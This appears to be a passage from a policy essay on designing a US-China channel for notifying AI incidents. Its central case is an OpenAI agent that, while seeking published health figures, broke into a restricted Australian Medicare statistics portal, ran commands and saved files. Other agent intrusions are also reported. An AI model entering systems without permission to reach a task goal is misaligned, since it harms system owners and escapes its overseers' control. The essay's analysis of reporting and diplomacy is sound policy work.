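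Companies usually hold the facts about AI incidents, so governments often have little first-hand knowledge to report. Al-Sayed observes that some of the year's intrusions came to light only because developers reported themselves. Others took longer to emerge. Hashim (2026) writes in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* that Google's models hacked several companies in May 2026, and that Google found out in July but disclosed nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in September. Governments' reliance on companies for the facts hinders sharing more than any other difference between AI and cyber incidents. It has one small advantage for diplomats, since a government can say "one of our companies had an accident" more easily than "our army did".

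Some AI incidents also happen without anyone intending harm. That favours sharing, because an accident is less shameful to disclose than a hostile operation, but the recipient may still not believe the notice.

Harm from an AI incident may also spread back to the country where it began. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had engaged with US government websites as well as foreign targets (MPR News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*, 2026). Over the summer they tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's site, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). If an agent had copied itself onto servers in several countries, the United States would want Chinese operators to shut down the copies in China before they spread back. This raises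 L and favours sharing. A computer worm poses the same problem, so AI incidents differ from cyber incidents here only in degree.

AI incidents may also become harder to keep secret. Hashim reports that researchers at Transluce, an AI safety organisation, found evidence that OpenAI agents had been trying to hack into websites since early March, months before the incidents known at the time. If outsiders can detect this activity, a government gains less by saying nothing. AI incidents would then be a little more like missile launches, which satellites can detect, though satellites are much more reliable than a research group that happens to look.

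### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia is a close American ally, so the case shows how notice from the source of an incident can turn out when political distrust is low.

OpenAI had asked an internal model to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model struggled to find the published figures and got into restricted parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands and saved files, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The portal holds statistics about Australia's public health insurance and is separate from the systems that handle claims and payments. This happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has given the date as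 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

Services Australia, which runs the portal, apparently did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it itself. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company then searched billions of training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August.

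On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and seems not to have mentioned the breach. OpenAI's security team gave notice on 10 September, at 2.42 am Canberra time, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real. On 14 September another OpenAI executive met senior Australian officials, again apparently without mentioning the breach. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Hashim dates the first technical exchange between the company and officials to 22 September, and Albanese told the public the next day in New York. In the published accounts, OpenAI gave the notice on its own, without the US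 government's involvement.

News of the breach therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for 29 days without telling Australia. In the last nine, the news passed through the Australian government. A perfect communication channel between the two governments could have eliminated only those nine days, unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner.

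OpenAI said it took 29 days because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings, Smalley and Greig report. Its wish to be thorough is understandable, but the notice was still incomplete. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while EconoTimes, citing OpenAI, says that the model obtained some. The company may have learned more in between, or the two accounts may refer to different kinds of credentials. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a further breach on 2 October. A first notice about an AI incident will probably need correcting, so both governments would do well to agree in advance that a correction is not an admission of lying.

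The same episode included a near miss. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age. OpenAI said that this activity "seemed consistent with public access" and was not serious enough to meet its criterion for disclosure. One case can't establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect from the inequality.

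Admitting the breach hurt OpenAI even though it was dealing with a friendly government. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Australia to answer lawmakers' questions, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. In November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with financial penalties and a duty on companies to report incidents rapidly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). His government also accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law. Much of his anger was about the delay and which inbox OpenAI notified, so a prompt call to a senior official would probably have harmed OpenAI less. Executives at other companies may still conclude that admitting a breach leads to a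 parliamentary hearing and a new law.

### If the portal had been Chinese

Suppose the agent had been looking for Chinese health statistics and had broken into a ministry's server in the same way. OpenAI would still not have known for 54 days, but Chinese investigators might have found the intruder during that time. They would have seen a program that ran commands without a password and wrote a small test file to the server, as a human intruder might to check whether he could change things there. China's Ministry of State Security could have linked this to the earlier intrusion at the National Time Service Center, which it blames on the US National Security Agency. If Beijing had asked Washington about it in July, American officials could have denied involvement in good faith.

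By mid-August, OpenAI would have known. Its lawyers would probably have wanted to consult the US government before the company wrote to a Chinese ministry, and US officials would have had their own reasons to wait. The actual email went out ten days before Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the prime minister's office heard a day before that meeting. A notice to Beijing in those weeks would have arrived during preparations for a summit. The Americans might have held it back until Xi had gone home, or used it to argue for the channel they were about to propose.

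Chinese officials could have checked part of the notice. OpenAI's email described the test file and how the agent got in, and a security team can look for both in its own logs. In that respect, a notice from the source is easier to verify than a denial. But the logs would not show why the agent broke in. To support its claim that nobody had ordered the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to show the agent's instructions and perhaps the record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence", but it would have been much less willing to give a Chinese agency detailed records from an unreleased model, and the US government might have forbidden it.

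Chinese state media reported the Australian case quite mildly. Xinhua's short news item *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) does not accuse the US government, and it includes Albanese's remark that the company had been constructive and open. So Beijing can treat such an event as a company's accident, at least when the victim is another country and the company has apologised. It would treat an intrusion into a Chinese ministry differently, particularly if China had found it first.

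The political follow-up with China would have been different too. Albanese could ring Altman and tell him that the delay was unacceptable, and lawmakers could question Kwon in person. An American executive is unlikely to fly to Beijing to be questioned. China would probably have held the US government responsible, although on 10 September there was no obvious American official to receive the complaint. A working AI incident channel would at least provide known contacts for both the original notice and the complaint.

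### Who should run the line

Several American researchers have proposed designs for the channel, most of them before the governments had settled its details. They disagree mainly about who should run it, what should trigger a notice and what a message should leave out.

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with support from CAISI, the government's AI testing body. The State Department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre. CAISI has agreements to test the major laboratories' models before release, so its staff would know whom to call at OpenAI. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and is close to the top leadership. They hope this would let a notice reach technical staff without first going through political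 leaders.

The channel in this design may be less civilian than it appears. The Cyberspace Administration is the state name of the party office in charge of CNCERT, which shares vulnerability reports with the Ministry of State Security. Karson and Koh recommend involving the agency in its state role rather than its party role, but that would hardly change who reads the messages, and an American sender would have to assume that Chinese intelligence sees every one. Civilian hosts still look better than military ones, because neither side would have to ask its military to apologise for a company's actions. For now, though, the US Treasury and He are in charge of the dialogue, and the plan includes neither of them.

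Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, sees merit in the nuclear centres as a model. Their short, fixed-format messages could force the two governments to think through technical and organisational questions they might otherwise postpone. But she considers the model pointless without state regulation of AI companies, because the centres carry news of governments' own actions. In the Medicare breach, 83 of the 92 days passed inside OpenAI, which supports her view.

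Her condition may not be met for years, because the Trump administration favours light regulation and relies largely on companies to come forward. Karson and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped but still want to begin now, because negotiating a channel takes time and the risks are growing quickly. Starting now seems better, provided that nobody mistakes the finished channel for a source of information. Officials can test the channel and agree on a format while there is little to send, which they could not do in the first hours of an incident.

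### What should trigger a notice

Christopher LaRoche wants the two governments to agree in advance which incidents call for a notice and what should happen when one arrives, according to EconoTimes. Participants at an earlier workshop, described in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Reddie, Shoker and Walker, 2023), warned that a crisis hotline would probably work only between states that agreed on the risk and on the value of talking in a crisis. Schemes for sharing incidents also faced difficulty defining an "AI incident" and worries about intellectual property and users' privacy.

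An undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, gives an example of precise criteria. Governments would have 48 hours to report any AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The report would describe the model, the failure, the harm, whether the developer had contained it, and what would happen next. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and developers from both countries would review them together.

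Karson and Koh define an AI incident much more narrowly, as one that endangers life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response".

Neither definition would clearly have covered the Medicare breach. Nobody died, no large loss is known, the breach did not call for a large-scale response, and it is doubtful that a statistics portal counts as critical infrastructure. Yet a similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry is the kind of event Beijing might misread. The memo's deadline also appears to run from the incident itself, but OpenAI took weeks to learn that there had been one. The memo's monetary threshold is low enough to cover many ordinary failures, and California's law on the same subject sets one 5,000 times as high.

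A threshold based on harm will miss incidents that are dangerous mainly because of how they look. Adding a simple test of whether the model entered a system in the other country without permission would catch most of them. A more basic objection to LaRoche's approach is that the two governments may never agree on definitions. OSCE states gave up on a common glossary, and Washington and Beijing do not yet use the same name for the technology. A reluctant sender could also use a precise threshold as a good excuse to stay silent about anything just below it. Shared criteria would therefore work better as a minimum for notification than as the whole rule.

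### What to leave out, and how to practise

Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. It would carry technical facts about shared risks such as malfunctions, thefts and misuse by criminals, while clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state would go elsewhere. A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the channel and how it works in each case, drawing on the distinction AI companies make between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The reasoning is sound, since CNCERT and American teams cooperated for years by accusing nobody. But in the first hours nobody knows whether an incident is adversarial, and a worried government most wants to know who is responsible, which the channel would exclude. A sender could partly address this by saying what it knows about its own side, for instance that the agent belonged to a company's training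 run, without asking the recipient to accept a finding about anyone else.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with even less, with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive, EconoTimes reports. This keeps V and D close to zero, and the two sides would learn each other's formats and working hours. Chan warns that distrust could slow the process. The cyber record also gives reason to doubt that harmless exchanges lead to more serious ones. The email line of 2016 was busy with messages about botnets, but there is no public sign that this made either government readier to discuss intrusions by the other's intelligence services. Chan's idea is an easy way to keep a line working, but nobody has shown that it builds enough trust for the hard cases.

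*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Karson and Koh likewise want regular exchanges outside emergencies. The response teams' experience suggests that people answer more readily when they have dealt with each other before. But regular meetings are also easy to cancel in protest. China suspended the cyber working group in 2014 on the day of the American charges, when the two sides had the most to discuss. Frequent automatic test messages between duty officers might survive better than meetings between senior officials, because cancelling them would attract less attention and so make a weaker protest.

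Lonergan sets a lower standard for the channel than most. She would judge it as a confidence-building measure, by whether it makes each side more transparent to the other and accidental escalation less likely. It need not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. That standard is realistic for two governments that treat AI as a race but fear some of the same accidents. It also gives both a reason to agree, since neither has to give up an advantage.

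The same modesty is the main weakness of her approach. A government can easily abandon a promise it gave up nothing to make, and a recipient that can't verify a notice can't tell whether it is honest or a cover story. The recipient can partly solve this by checking notices against its own logs. If American officials sent Beijing a few notices that named a server, a time and a file, and Chinese technicians confirmed each one, Beijing would have some reason to believe the next. But the Americans would have to begin with incidents minor enough to admit, and those are the near misses that governments have the least reason to report.
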